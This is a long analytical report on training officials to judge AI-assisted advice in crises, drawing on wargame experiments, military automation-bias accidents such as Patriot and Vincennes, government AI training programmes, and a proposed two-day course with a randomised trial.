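*Algorithms and Influence Artificial Intelligence and Crisis Decision-Making* (Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg, 2022) reports a survey experiment with US national security experts. When a rival's weapon killed American troops by accident, the experts thought retaliation more deserved if the weapon used AI than if it involved only human operators. But they were less willing to take military action when AI rather than human analysts had interpreted the intelligence. AI can therefore make such experts more or less inclined to use force, depending on whose AI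 it is and what it does.

Judging an AI accident more harshly may be reasonable. A government that fields an unreliable weapon chose to take that risk, and the threat of retaliation might make it more careful. But officials would be wrong to assume that the attack was intended without looking for signs of a malfunction. Training should teach them to consider that possibility and leave them to decide how much to forgive.

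Uncertainty about a rival's AI may also matter. In *Algorithmic Stability*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports on two games it ran in early 2023. The 29 players each had at least ten years' experience in national security. They advised a fictional nuclear-armed country, Green State, in a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival, Purple State. Players were randomly assigned to two groups. One group received an estimate of Purple State's AI capabilities. The other knew that Purple State had AI but not how the country used it. Everything else was the same, including Purple State's scripted moves.

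In the first round, the two groups chose about equally forceful responses on average. The informed group chose the mildest type of signal ten times and the uninformed group four times. The uninformed group preferred moderately forceful moves that might test the rival. Both groups expected about the same risk of nuclear escalation. The clearest difference came in the third round, after Purple State had launched widespread conventional strikes. The uninformed group chose a significantly stronger military response, and its players argued for "escalating to de-escalate".

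CSIS suggests that countries may escalate to find out what a rival can do. This is plausible, but it rests on one significant difference among several comparisons. The players in each group also discussed the crisis together, so one persuasive person could have influenced many of the choices. *Artificial intelligence and the future of strategic stability* describes the evidence in this field as nascent at best and notes that the risks of AI might instead make leaders more cautious. Instructors should therefore not teach that a rival's AI makes escalation likely.

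The CSIS design is still a good model for a training exercise because it had a comparison group, which most exercises lack. Suppose a rival's drone sinks a patrol boat. Half the participants read that a human operator controlled the drone, and half read that an AI did. Everyone writes down a recommended response before the discussion starts, and the organisers then compare the two sets of answers. With 16 people, a difference could easily be due to chance, but organisers could pool the answers from many sessions.

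The group would then propose at least three explanations for the attack, such as an order from the rival's leader, a system working as its designers intended, and a malfunction. For each one, participants would say what evidence they would expect to find. They would also draft a message to someone with the authority to stop further attacks. Players in both CSIS groups sought this kind of direct contact because they worried that a rival's automated warning systems might misread their moves.

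Officials would not learn from any of this what a particular rival's AI can do. For that they need intelligence, which may be secret, out of date or missing. Chivvis and Kavanagh hoped that training would improve leaders' understanding of an adversary's intentions, but neither their workshop nor these experiments tested whether it does. For now, a course can more realistically teach officials to keep several explanations open.

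### Corruption of one's own tool

The CSIS players who knew about their rival's AI discussed ways to confuse the systems that helped its leaders analyse the crisis. Players in the uninformed group worried that damaging the rival's communications could leave its algorithms giving worse advice based on old information. An adversary could have the same ideas about a tool used in London or Berlin. The tool could go on producing fluent summaries even when the reports behind them were false or missing.

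An exercise can introduce this kind of attack without teaching anyone how to carry it out. The team uses a training copy of its tool to summarise incoming reports. Partway through, the organisers remove one source of reports or add some false ones. Accurate information still arrives by another route, such as a phone call from an embassy, and eventually conflicts with the tool's summaries.

The organisers record how long the team takes to notice the corruption, whether anyone opens the original reports, and who decides to stop using the tool. The team then has to finish the turn without it. A team that can't has found a serious gap in its procedures, even if it noticed the problem at once.

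In some sessions the tool should be right and the embassy wrong. Otherwise officials would learn to abandon the tool at the first disagreement, and an adversary could exploit that by planting a rumour that someone had tampered with the tool. Organisers should warn participants beforehand that the exercise will include false information, and should correct all of it in the debrief.

### When an AI plays the adversary

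AI can also play the opponent. In November 2025, George Mason University's National Security Institute had ChatGPT 4.0 play Russia against 15 defence attachés and other senior military representatives from 12 NATO countries. Wolfe (2026) explains in *Playing the Adversary* that the institute designed the game to test the AI, not to train the participants or evaluate their decisions. The game is therefore evidence about whether an AI can make a useful opponent, but not about whether people learn from playing against one.

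The crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform, under naval escort, in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard, an Arctic archipelago. In each turn the attachés had 30 minutes to reach a majority decision. ChatGPT received the same scenario and followed instructions that weighted Russian institutions and priorities and penalized escalation based on the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. A gamemaster checked its moves for obvious errors but did not rewrite them. The attachés and four outside experts on Russia then judged how realistic ChatGPT had been.

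They found much of ChatGPT's behaviour credible. When Norway tried to board the platform, ChatGPT sent armed coast guard vessels, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and staged video footage that made the boarding look like aggression. This split the attachés, some of whom wanted to press on while others feared losing the public argument. ChatGPT also invented a legal basis for Russia's presence, just plausible enough to make them debate how to answer it. Some participants said that ChatGPT's speed kept them under pressure.

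But the experts thought it too rational. It never made a nuclear threat, took a disproportionate step or contacted another leader privately to apply pressure. It raised the pressure gradually, almost regardless of what NATO did, whereas the experts described a Russian leadership that can swing between restraint and sudden, drastic action. Its operations ran without the delays, corruption and poor communication that hamper real ones. It once proposed a UN conference on the Arctic environment that served no clear Russian goal.

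ChatGPT also got facts wrong. It based a "Scientific Safety Zone" on a 1974 convention on safety at sea, but the Latvian attaché pointed out that the convention provides for no such zones. It also offered Poland better terms for Russian liquefied natural gas, which Russia does not export to Poland. A newer model might avoid these mistakes. But the attachés also struggled to work out what Russia wanted, because the AI explained what a move achieved but not why it had rejected the alternatives. Wolfe attributes this mainly to the instructions, which did not include a request for that reasoning.

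### Whether an AI opponent teaches a false picture

An official who has spent a day playing against this version of Russia might expect the real one to be just as measured. That could be worse than having no expectation, because the official would be confident in it. The danger is greater if the AI does everything else well, since a convincing legal argument or press release makes the whole portrayal seem realistic.

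The two George Mason games give some reason to take this seriously. GPT-4 was cautious when it played the United States, and ChatGPT was measured when it played Russia, so both models may have leaned towards restraint whichever country they represented. The comparison is only suggestive, because the Russian role came with a penalty for escalation that would have encouraged caution anyway. An organiser could check by having the same model play several countries and seeing whether experts can tell the countries apart.

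Human role-players can mislead trainees too. Jaffer and Jones had this worry about the Americans who played China. Wolfe adds that expert role-players are expensive, hard to find in large numbers and have biases of their own. But no human team played Russia in the Arctic game, so we don't know whether the AI gave a worse picture than people would have. In a fair test, experts would rate written records of moves by human and AI opponents without being told which was which.

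Better instructions may solve part of the problem. Wolfe recommends giving the AI a clear goal, a profile of the leader and events that trigger a sharp change in behaviour, such as a public humiliation. These changes could make the opponent less predictable, but its behaviour would still reflect the experts' own theory of the leader. If that theory is wrong, the AI will portray the leader convincingly but inaccurately. Wolfe acknowledges that the accuracy of such behaviour is inherently difficult to verify.

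How much the flaw matters depends on what the exercise is for. If officials are practising how to question a tool or verify a video, the opponent only has to create believable problems, and a fictional country would do. CSIS used fictional countries partly so that players' views about real ones would influence them less. If officials are supposed to learn how the Russian government behaves, people who know it well should lead the debrief. They could go through the AI's main moves and say where the real government might have acted differently. Organisers could also run the same crisis against two or three versions of the opponent, one cautious and another reckless, so that officials don't treat one version's behaviour as a forecast.

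An AI opponent that responds to every move also makes groups harder to compare, because each group faces a different crisis. A scripted opponent like Purple State is less lifelike, but it presents every group with the same problems. Organisers who want to measure the effect of training should use a script for the test and keep the AI opponent for practice.

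## Accident inquiries and reports from government training programmes

Accident inquiries examine what people did with an automated system when lives depended on it, and several have found fault with training. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, compares some of the best-known cases. Its most relevant comparison is between two American air defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar, help crews identify them, and can fire without a human command.

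Both systems entered service in the 1980s, and neither resembles a chatbot. Their users were operators with minutes or seconds to act, so the accidents are only indirectly relevant to ministers. But the crews had to decide whether a machine's assessment was right, and their employers had trained them to do so.

### How the Army trained Patriot crews

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot units engaged 11 targets. Nine were ballistic missiles. The other two were friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and three airmen died.

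The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the first loss. Patriot classified the descending Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew sent a signal asking the aircraft to identify itself, got no reply and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. If they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

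The board of inquiry found that the crew were "fully trained", and they had completed everything the Army required. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had concentrated on generic threats rather than on recognising false alarms, which was the skill they needed.

John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, assessed the Patriot friendly-fire accidents for the Army. He explains in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) that earlier tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but this knowledge never reached the operators' training. The Army's inquiry criticised training that emphasised "rote drills versus the exercise of high-level judgment". According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic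 missiles for 12 years and had lost some of their skill at tracking everything else in the air.

The Army had a reason for teaching crews to trust Patriot. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, noted that a largely automatic system would be necessary against a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, however, Patriot faced nine missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, more than 4,000 for each missile. That ratio shows how many opportunities there were for a false alarm. It is not Patriot's error rate, since nine of the 11 targets were real. In signal detection terms, the crews had learned a threshold suited to a heavy missile attack rather than to the conditions in Iraq.

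*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes a different cause for the loss of the F/A-18. After the Tornado accident, units kept Patriot in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until someone had taken a second look. Radar interference then produced a false missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired.

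Practice in judging radar tracks would not have prevented this, because the officer either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot what the order would do in that mode. A department that adds a safeguard to an AI decision tool, such as a warning light or a second approval, likewise has to train people in how the safeguard works.

The Army later added similar incidents to its training and taught crews to question Patriot's classifications. The Defense Science Board had recommended practice with "unbriefed surprises". Hawley reports that crews still make such errors in tests of new software, particularly when events depart from the script. The engineering students with the simulated life-support system had the same trouble with failures they had not practised. But the Army's courses had not become much longer, so Hawley's observation does not show that longer practice with more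 varied errors would fail.

### What Aegis crews did with correct data

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita present the Navy as the Army's opposite. Several sailors help identify an aircraft even when Aegis is in an automatic mode, and a 1991 training manual warns that the identification equipment may malfunction. Yet on 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, while fighting Iranian gunboats, shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita conclude that people trained to be sceptical of a system can fail to trust it when it is right.

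This evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because the manual appeared three years after the accident and so cannot show what the Vincennes crew had learned. Its rule for crews short of time was also to assume that an aircraft was an enemy if it did not send the correct response, which did not encourage restraint. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident*, the crew had trained on Aegis for a year, including in simulated combat, but had never faced the psychological pressure of a real fight.

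It is also unclear what correct output the crew rejected. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita say that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) contradicts this. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff writes there that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify a type of aircraft, and that people still had to judge this. Aegis did record the altitude correctly. The airliner was climbing, but about 20 to 30 seconds before the captain decided to fire, a crew member began reporting that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might. Three others in the control room also believed this, though perhaps not independently.

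The crew may have read accurate data about the wrong aircraft. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* explains that Aegis had given the airliner a new track number and reassigned its old one to a US Navy jet. When the captain asked about the old number, the crew answered that the aircraft was descending, which was true of the jet. *The Vicennes incident*, a Naval Postgraduate School study, examines this mix-up as a possible explanation. If that explanation is right, the captain was using the number to mean the airliner after the system had assigned it to the jet. A leader who asks an AI whether an attack is "likely" can misunderstand the answer in a similar way.

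The Vincennes case therefore shows that a crew can act against correct data, but not that training in scepticism causes this. Air France Flight 447, another of CSET's cases, is a clearer example of people disregarding a correct warning. In 2009 ice disrupted the aircraft's speed readings and the autopilot switched off. The crew then put the aircraft into a stall and did not recognise it, although the stall warning was sounding. There were so many other alerts that they struggled to work out what was happening. Training with seeded errors also needs correct warnings, some of them mixed in with many less important ones.

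In 1988, the commander of USS Sides, an American ship near the Vincennes, judged that the aircraft was an airliner. He did not pass on his judgement because he assumed that the Vincennes, with its Aegis radar, had a better picture. A policy adviser who correctly doubts a brief might keep quiet for the same reason if another department has a more advanced tool.

A more recent accident further weakens the contrast between the Army and the Navy. In December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook two returning US jets for missiles fired from Yemen. It shot one down, though the crew ejected and survived, and narrowly missed the other. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship's identification system was not working and the sailors on watch did not know. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that investigators also criticised the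 crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology, which is the error CSET associates with the Army.

The Gettysburg had operated with its carrier group for only seven of the previous 45 days. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's summary of the findings lists too few opportunities to train together and a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser", meaning that people did not challenge a bad decision strongly enough. Training each adviser separately would not correct either problem, so a minister and the staff who prepare the minister's briefs need to practise together, including how a junior official interrupts.

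### Civilian cases

In Victoria, Australia, a child protection worker who had received no AI training used ChatGPT to help draft a report for the Children's Court. Reboot Democracy's *From Curiosity to Capability* recounts that the worker pasted in confidential details about the family and did not notice that the chatbot's text understated signs of danger.

These two mistakes call for different training. A short lesson and a clear rule would probably stop most people from pasting confidential details into a public chatbot. Noticing that a draft understates a risk is harder, because every sentence may be defensible even though the emphasis is wrong. The worker would have had to compare the draft with the case notes and ask which facts a judge most needed to know.

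The Victorian case is often used to argue for training. The argument is reasonable, but the case does not show that a course would have prevented the second mistake. The doctors in Pakistan had taken an AI course and still followed flawed advice. The Victorian case does show that such errors can reach an official document even when a professional with access to the facts is using the tool.

Managers were most at fault in the British Post Office scandal. A faulty accounting system, which did not use AI, led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, who ran local branches. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita describe how people accepted the system's figures despite substantial evidence against them, and preferred to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters were thieves. This case is closer to a minister's position than any of the military accidents, because senior officials rarely see a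 tool's screen but do see complaints. Many separate complaints about the same system are a reason to test it.

CSET's other cases involve products that changed after people had learned to use them. Boeing added flight-control software to its 737 Max without explaining it well to pilots, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. US investigators found that the pilots had not responded as Boeing had assumed. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars and updated their software to keep drivers attentive, but gave drivers no training, only written notes they could ignore. Governments that use AI tools face the same problem whenever a supplier releases a new model.

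### What an inquiry can show about training

Inquiries are good at finding what a course left out. The Tornado board could compare what the crew had practised with what they needed that night, and it found that nobody had taught them to identify false alarms. A trial would have revealed this only if its designers had thought to include a false alarm.

How much the omission mattered is much less clear. The board named eight contributory factors, and training was only part of one. A working transponder on the Tornado would have prevented the accident, and narrower criteria for classifying a target as a missile might have too. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that brittleness and opacity in military AI are design problems rather than operator problems, and that the conditions for oversight are largely fixed once a system is in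 use. The Tornado inquiry partly supports this, since Patriot's broad criteria caused the false alarm. But even well-designed tools produce some false alarms, and someone has to recognise them.

Sources also disagree about how long the Patriot crew had to respond. The British board puts it at about one minute, and Hawley at less than 10 seconds. With a minute, a trained crew might have contacted another unit or waited for the track to change. If they had less than 10 seconds, training could have changed little beyond their first reaction, which would strengthen the case for a better design.

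Another difficulty is that inquiries follow failures. Patriot crews with the same training also engaged nine real missiles, none of which caused damage or killed coalition troops. Crews who had learned to hesitate might have spared the Tornado but let a missile through. An inquiry into the Tornado cannot count the missiles a more cautious crew would have let through, so its findings favour caution. A course built only from such accidents could end up like Course A.

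Hindsight makes all this worse, because investigators know which warning mattered and the crew did not. The inquiries handled this problem differently. After the F/A-18 loss, an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer who had failed to abort the missile in flight, because it thought there had been enough evidence to abort. Hawley calls this an obvious case of hindsight bias and says the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. In the Vincennes case, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs judged the captain by what the captain believed at the time and found "no other prudent or responsible course". The Gettysburg investigators judged that ship's captain by all the information available to him, including information he had not taken in.

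Judging people only by what they believed excuses a team that gave its captain false information, and the armed forces had an obvious interest in that verdict. Judging them by all the information available assumes that someone could have picked out the important facts in time. For training, it is more useful to ask what most competent people would have done with the same information. Investigators could test this by giving new crews the same reports in the same order, without revealing the outcome, and mixing in cases where the threat was real. If most of these crews also fired, replacing the officer would achieve little.

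Predictions made before an accident offer some protection against hindsight. Hawley says he warned in a 1992 paper, unpublished at the time, about the dangers of relying on Patriot's automatic mode. He also says a member of the Army's investigating team later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. This is Hawley's own account, and people tend to remember the warnings that came true. Still, it suggests that a department should ask its specialists now how they expect officials to misuse a tool, and build training around their answers.

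### Who has a duty to train

The training clause of the political declaration on military AI covers personnel who "use or approve the use" of such systems, which could include a defence minister who authorises one. But the declaration is not legally binding, and it sets no test of whether personnel have understood their training.

Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act requires organisations that provide or use AI systems to ensure, "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate the systems on their behalf. Training must take account of what those people already know and where they will use the system. The duty has applied since February 2025 and covers public authorities, though the Act exempts systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes. Article 4 prescribes no minimum hours, examination or certificate. In November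 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing the duty with a requirement that governments and the Commission encourage AI literacy, so a department should check the current text before relying on Article 4.

The draft American guidance that Chivvis and Kavanagh mentioned became final in 2024, and the White House budget office replaced it in April 2025. The new memorandum requires federal agencies to train and assess people who operate "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. It does not cover national security systems. The AI Training Act of 2022 created training for federal employees who buy and manage AI, and requires the budget office to measure participation and collect feedback.

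The United Kingdom relies mainly on guidance. The government's *AI Playbook*, published in February 2025, tells departments that their staff need the skills to use AI and that people should keep meaningful control over it.

Most of these rules focus on the person who operates the tool, so they may not cover a minister who reads an AI-assisted brief and makes the decision. Departments can also satisfy most of them without checking whether anyone can spot a wrong recommendation. A sensible department would treat the legal duty as a minimum and write its own rule covering everyone who acts on a tool's output.

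### What the large programmes teach and count

InnovateUS, an American organisation that offers free courses to public servants, has trained more than 250,000 people. That total covers courses in human-centred design and data analysis as well as AI, so it overstates how many people have studied AI. Lee Rainie and Gregory Porumbescu, who introduced the first report from its research observatory in October 2026, list 32,981 people trained in Washington, DC, 29,000 in Indiana and 28,000 in Ohio. Washington requires its staff to take responsible AI training, according to InnovateUS's *Upskilling the Public Sector*, so attendance there is weak evidence of the course's quality.

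The observatory found that public servants want help understanding how AI fits their jobs, learning to use it and knowing what their employers allow. It calls the findings on confidence after training encouraging, and says early evidence suggests that the courses are closing the learning gap. It also acknowledges that training alone does not show whether learning turns into good judgement. It next aims to find out whether the training affects everyday work and services. Because InnovateUS is evaluating its own courses, this research would be more convincing if outside researchers designed the tests.

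Participants' confidence is a poor substitute for a test of how well they judge advice. People who liked a course are more likely to finish it and answer its survey, which can inflate the average confidence rating. Even an accurate average would measure only how capable people feel, which may not match their skill.

Government Technology reports that 87% of participants in New York State's pilot had no previous AI training and 41% had never used generative AI. They took InnovateUS courses while using a chatbot based on Google's Gemini, and were more confident by the end. Some of the increase may have come from the chatbot rather than the courses. If the chatbot was usually right and nobody pointed out its mistakes, participants could have become confident for the wrong reasons.

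Pennsylvania trained 175 state employees to use ChatGPT responsibly, and they used it for drafting, research and summarising long documents. Reboot Democracy reports that, by the employees' own estimates, the tool saved them an average of 95 minutes on days when they used it. This figure does not separate the effect of the tool from any effect of the training.

Measuring time saved can also reward the wrong habit. Suppose two employees use ChatGPT to summarise the same long report. One pastes the summary into a brief without checking it and saves 95 minutes. The other spends 30 minutes checking the summary, finds an outdated figure and saves 65 minutes. A survey of time saved would rank the careless employee higher. The experiment with consultants gives some support for this concern.

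India has the largest programme, which uses an online platform called iGOT Karmayogi. The Deccan Chronicle's *Govt Prioritising AI, Digital Skills Training for Civil Servants* (2026) reports how many government employees are enrolled on the platform and how many courses it offers in AI and other new technologies. The platform teaches many subjects, so the enrolment figure does not show how many people have studied AI. The table shows how each programme's figure could improve while officials got no better at judging AI advice, or even got worse.

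| Programme | Reported figure | How it could rise without better judgement |
|---|---|---|
| InnovateUS | More than 250,000 people trained | More people take courses that teach only how to write prompts |
| iGOT Karmayogi, India | About 17 million employees enrolled | More employees open accounts without studying AI |
| New York State pilot | 36% increase in confidence | People trust the tool more because they never learn of its mistakes |
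| Pennsylvania pilot | 95 minutes saved on days of use | People stop checking |

International comparisons have the same gap. ITIF's *Over 70% of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI* (2026) describes a Google-sponsored survey of 3,335 public servants that scores ten countries on five measures: enthusiasm; confidence and support; approved tools and clear guidance; use in everyday work; and access to training. A country could score highly on all five even if its officials rarely noticed when an AI tool gave a wrong answer.

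Programmes for legislators and their staff tend to have a different purpose. Stanford University has run a three-day AI boot camp for US congressional staff since 2022. It gives them a useful understanding of a technology that Congress may regulate, but an aide can learn a great deal about AI policy without practising on a flawed AI summary of a bill. Organisers could add that exercise in an afternoon.

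The Patriot programme shows why counting completed courses is not enough to judge whether a unit is ready. Hawley and colleagues watched a unit prepare for a 2006 test of new software. The unit completed its training events, so attendance records would have suggested it was ready, but individuals and crews did not reach the required level of performance. In the test's simulated engagements, crews again fired on friendly aircraft, under conditions like those of 2003.

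The large programmes could collect better evidence quite cheaply. InnovateUS could choose 2,000 people at random from those who enrol in an AI course, then give half of them a short test before the course and the other half the same test after it. The test would be an AI-written brief containing several false statements and several true but surprising ones. If the share of false statements that people caught rose from 40% to 50%, the standard error of that increase would be about two percentage points, so chance would be unlikely to explain it. InnovateUS would also need to count how many true statements people wrongly flagged, and to follow up those who dropped out, since people who finish a course may have been more careful from the start.

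## A two-day programme and a trial to test it

Nobody has run the proposed programme as a whole, and most of the evidence for its parts comes from students, doctors and members of the public. Each course is for 48 people from 12 offices. Each office sends one senior official and the three advisers who brief that official most often.

| When | What participants do | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The week before, 80 minutes | Baseline test of 20 cases, with a wrong recommendation in ten | Doctors who had taken a 20-hour AI course still followed seeded errors |
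| Day 1, morning | 24 practice cases, with the correct answer after each | Jones and colleagues found that students learned to resist a bad adviser only with feedback |
| Day 1, early afternoon | Write rules for where the tool is weak and try them on new cases | Only half the people in one experiment could accurately describe an AI's weak areas unaided |
| Day 1, late afternoon | Timed drills, with a written judgement before the tool's advice | People in a hurry copied more of an AI's poor answers when they saw its advice first |
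| Day 2, morning | Crisis exercise in three groups of 16 | Students who had practised with a tool's failures missed fewer than those who had only heard a warning |
| Day 2, afternoon | Debrief, then a final test of 20 new cases | New cases show whether people learned a skill or remembered answers |

The practice cases mix right and wrong recommendations, because people who only see a tool fail learn only to distrust it. After each answer, the instructor asks which change in the evidence would change the right decision. Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, calls this a flip question. The tool's output doesn't contain the answer, so someone who copied its recommendation probably won't be able to give one. Trattner predicts that people remember a rule mainly because they tried to apply it themselves, even if the attempt failed. The theory is so far based on earlier research and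 simulations, but a flip question takes only a minute and helps the instructor see who was copying.

Before the session on rules, the organisers run the tool on about 200 requests with known answers. Each office writes rules based on the errors it saw that morning, then compares them with the full results. An office might have written "weak on law" when the tool handles statutes well but makes mistakes on recent amendments.

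The crisis exercise has two turns. Its groups are about the size of those that Shamir and colleagues ran with senior officials in three European countries. In the first turn, an uncrewed vessel from a rival state cuts an undersea cable. The evidence fits a deliberate order, an AI acting as its designers intended, or a malfunction, and the script leaves the cause open. Each participant writes down a response before the group discussion. In the second turn, the department's tool summarises incoming reports but leaves out one that points to a malfunction, while the rival dismisses a genuine recording as a deepfake. The organisers record whether anyone finds the missing report, what the group does about the recording, and how many explanations the group is still considering at the end.

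The final test covers subjects that the course did not, because gains on a course's own quizzes may not carry over to other tests. *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025) found that small groups of trainees improved on the quizzes after each unit of an AI course, but not significantly on a separate test of AI literacy.

### One practice case in full

This case is invented. It is evening on 12 May, and heavy rain is falling above the Marn dam. The official must decide whether to evacuate the village below it. The case file holds the dam's 2021 operating manual, a 14-page inspection report from February and the night's forecast. The rule is to evacuate if the forecast peak reaches the evacuation level. The tool has read all three documents and produces this advice:

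> Do not evacuate Lower Marn tonight. Keep the rescue service on standby and review the decision at 06:00. The reservoir stood at 41.2 metres at 18:00. Overnight rain should raise it by 0.9 metres, to a peak of 42.1 metres. The evacuation level is 43.0 metres (Operating Manual, 2021), 0.9 metres above that peak. Engineers inspected the dam in February. They found wear on one spillway gate and judged the dam safe to operate under interim restrictions until repairs in the autumn. A night evacuation of 600 residents, many of them elderly, would carry risks of its own.

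The seeded error is an outdated evacuation level. Page 9 of the inspection report lowers the level to 42.0 metres until the engineers repair the gate. The forecast peak is 0.1 metres above that, so the right decision is to evacuate. The tool cites a real source for the old figure, and the rest of its output is correct.

The clue is the phrase "interim restrictions" together with the dates. A 2021 manual cannot include restrictions that engineers imposed this February, so the official needs to find out what they restrict. Searching the inspection report for the word "restrictions" takes less than a minute.

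The instructor gives the correct decision as soon as everyone has answered, then asks who opened the inspection report and what they concluded from it. Some people will have opened it, read that the dam was safe and stopped there. Others will have found the 43.0 figure in the manual and felt reassured, without checking that the figure was still in force. The group then turns the lesson into a rule, such as "Before relying on a limit, check whether a newer document changes it."

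The flip question offers four changes to the case:

- The engineers finished the repairs in April.
- The inspection took place in January.
- The village has 900 residents.
- Another forecaster supplied the same figures.

Only the first changes the right decision, because the level would return to 43.0 metres and the tool's advice would be correct.

The next case looks almost identical, but the restrictions in its inspection report only keep boats away from the spillway, and this time the tool is right. An official who has learned only to distrust old manuals will needlessly evacuate hundreds of people in the middle of the night.

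### Why officials should train with their staff

Suppose an adviser has to cut the tool's advice on the Marn dam to half a page. The paragraph about the inspection is an obvious cut, because its only point seems to be that the dam is safe. The senior official would then read a precise figure with a source and a comfortable margin, and would have no way to spot the error.

The official could still ask which figure decides the matter and whether anything newer affects it. Those questions help only if the adviser has checked or is willing to admit not having checked. Training together lets officials practise asking them and lets advisers practise both answering and interrupting. In 1988 the commander of USS Sides correctly judged that an approaching aircraft was not a threat, but he did not interrupt.

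Differences in rank can spoil this exercise. *Major challenges and barriers for successful management of health exercises* cites research that lists organisational hierarchy among the barriers to running practical exercises. The instructor should therefore collect written answers before anyone speaks, display them without names and ask the senior official to speak last.

Each person should also practise alone before working with the office. In *A Comparison of Individual and Team Skill Acquisition, Retention (Decay), and Reacquisition*, Arthur, Naber and colleagues (2025) trained 27 three-student teams on a simulated oil-rig rescue for five hours over two days, then brought them back after an average of 73 days. Teams that began with a team mission scored about 93 points lower than at the end of training, while teams whose members first did a ten-minute mission alone scored about 35 points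 lower. The second group's ten extra minutes of practice may explain part of the gap, but ten minutes is easy to fit in before a joint exercise.

### How others have evaluated courses like this

The methods used in most evaluations of crisis exercises would not show whether this programme worked. In *Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness*, Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 13 studies. Ten measured participants' reactions and ten measured learning, but only two looked at behaviour afterwards. One study assigned participants at random, and one retested participants' knowledge a week later.

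Trainers often assess small groups only with a questionnaire, which measures confidence rather than skill. *Managing infectious mass casualty incidents in port environments* reports that 17 participants' ratings of their own competence rose by an average of 34.8 percentage points after a field exercise.

Objective tests are possible, though. HSToday's *Why the Homeland Security Workforce Must Learn to “Play Games”* describes a seven-week simulation course at Duke University in which more than 60 students improved on objective measures of perspective-taking and causal reasoning. One of the article's two authors runs the company that designed the simulation, which is a good reason to have outsiders evaluate a course.

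Randomised trials with officials are rare but feasible. *Training Policymakers in Econometrics* (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2021) reports a trial with about 200 new recruits to Pakistan's elite civil service, whom it calls deputy ministers. A lottery gave each recruit either a book on cause and effect in statistics or a self-help book, followed by essays and a workshop on the same subject. About two months after the workshop, the recruits chose between a deworming programme and school computer labs, then read the results of a randomised study of deworming and chose again. Among those trained in statistics, support for deworming rose from 40% to 80%. The researchers had recommended the computer labs beforehand, so the recruits who switched to deworming were not just trying to please them.

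A later trial in Pakistan tested training in AI itself. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups. The first received JudgeGPT, an AI legal assistant, and training in how to use it. The second received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the third received only the general course. Judges trained to use JudgeGPT used it about four times as much as those who received it with the general course. They also shifted towards tasks such as improving text and away from open-ended legal questions, where errors are harder to check.

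This is the best evidence so far that training can change how working officials use AI. It suggests they can learn which tasks suit a tool. But the researchers planted no errors, so nobody knows whether the trained judges were better at noticing when JudgeGPT was wrong. A trial of the two-day programme would need to measure that.

### The design of the trial

Twenty-four offices take the baseline test. The organisers pair offices with similar scores and toss a coin to decide which office in each pair trains first. The other trains after the three-month follow-up. Until then, it gets whatever AI briefing the department normally provides, so the trial compares the programme with what officials would otherwise have received.

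The trial has to assign whole offices rather than individuals because colleagues train together, and an adviser who had taken the course would affect the briefs of an untrained official in the same office.

Both groups take the second test in the week of the first course and the third test three months later. Each test has 20 new cases, with ten right and ten wrong recommendations. The organisers write all 60 cases in advance and randomly divide them among the tests, so that one test is not much harder than another. The main outcome is the share of wrong recommendations that people follow in the second test. The organisers should register this choice publicly before the trial starts, so that they cannot later pick whichever result looks best.

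The evaluators also have to report the share of right recommendations that people follow, because a course that only taught people to distrust the tool could still do well on the main outcome. A computer can mark the cases with known answers. Each office also writes one brief per test, which two experts mark without knowing which office wrote it or whether that office has had the training. The experts' marks should count for less than the computer's, because experts can disagree about quality. In Mehmood and colleagues' trial with judges, two experienced lawyers compared pairs of judicial opinions without knowing which came later, and they agreed on the better one only 73% of the time.

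For the third test, everyone uses an updated version of the tool and receives the supplier's notes on what has changed. The organisers rerun their 200 requests to find the new version's weaknesses. They then include in the test several cases in which the old version usually failed and the new one is right. If trained officials reject the tool's correct advice in these cases more often than untrained ones, the course has taught them a rule that is now out of date. If the supplier has not updated the tool in three months, the organisers can use another supplier's model.

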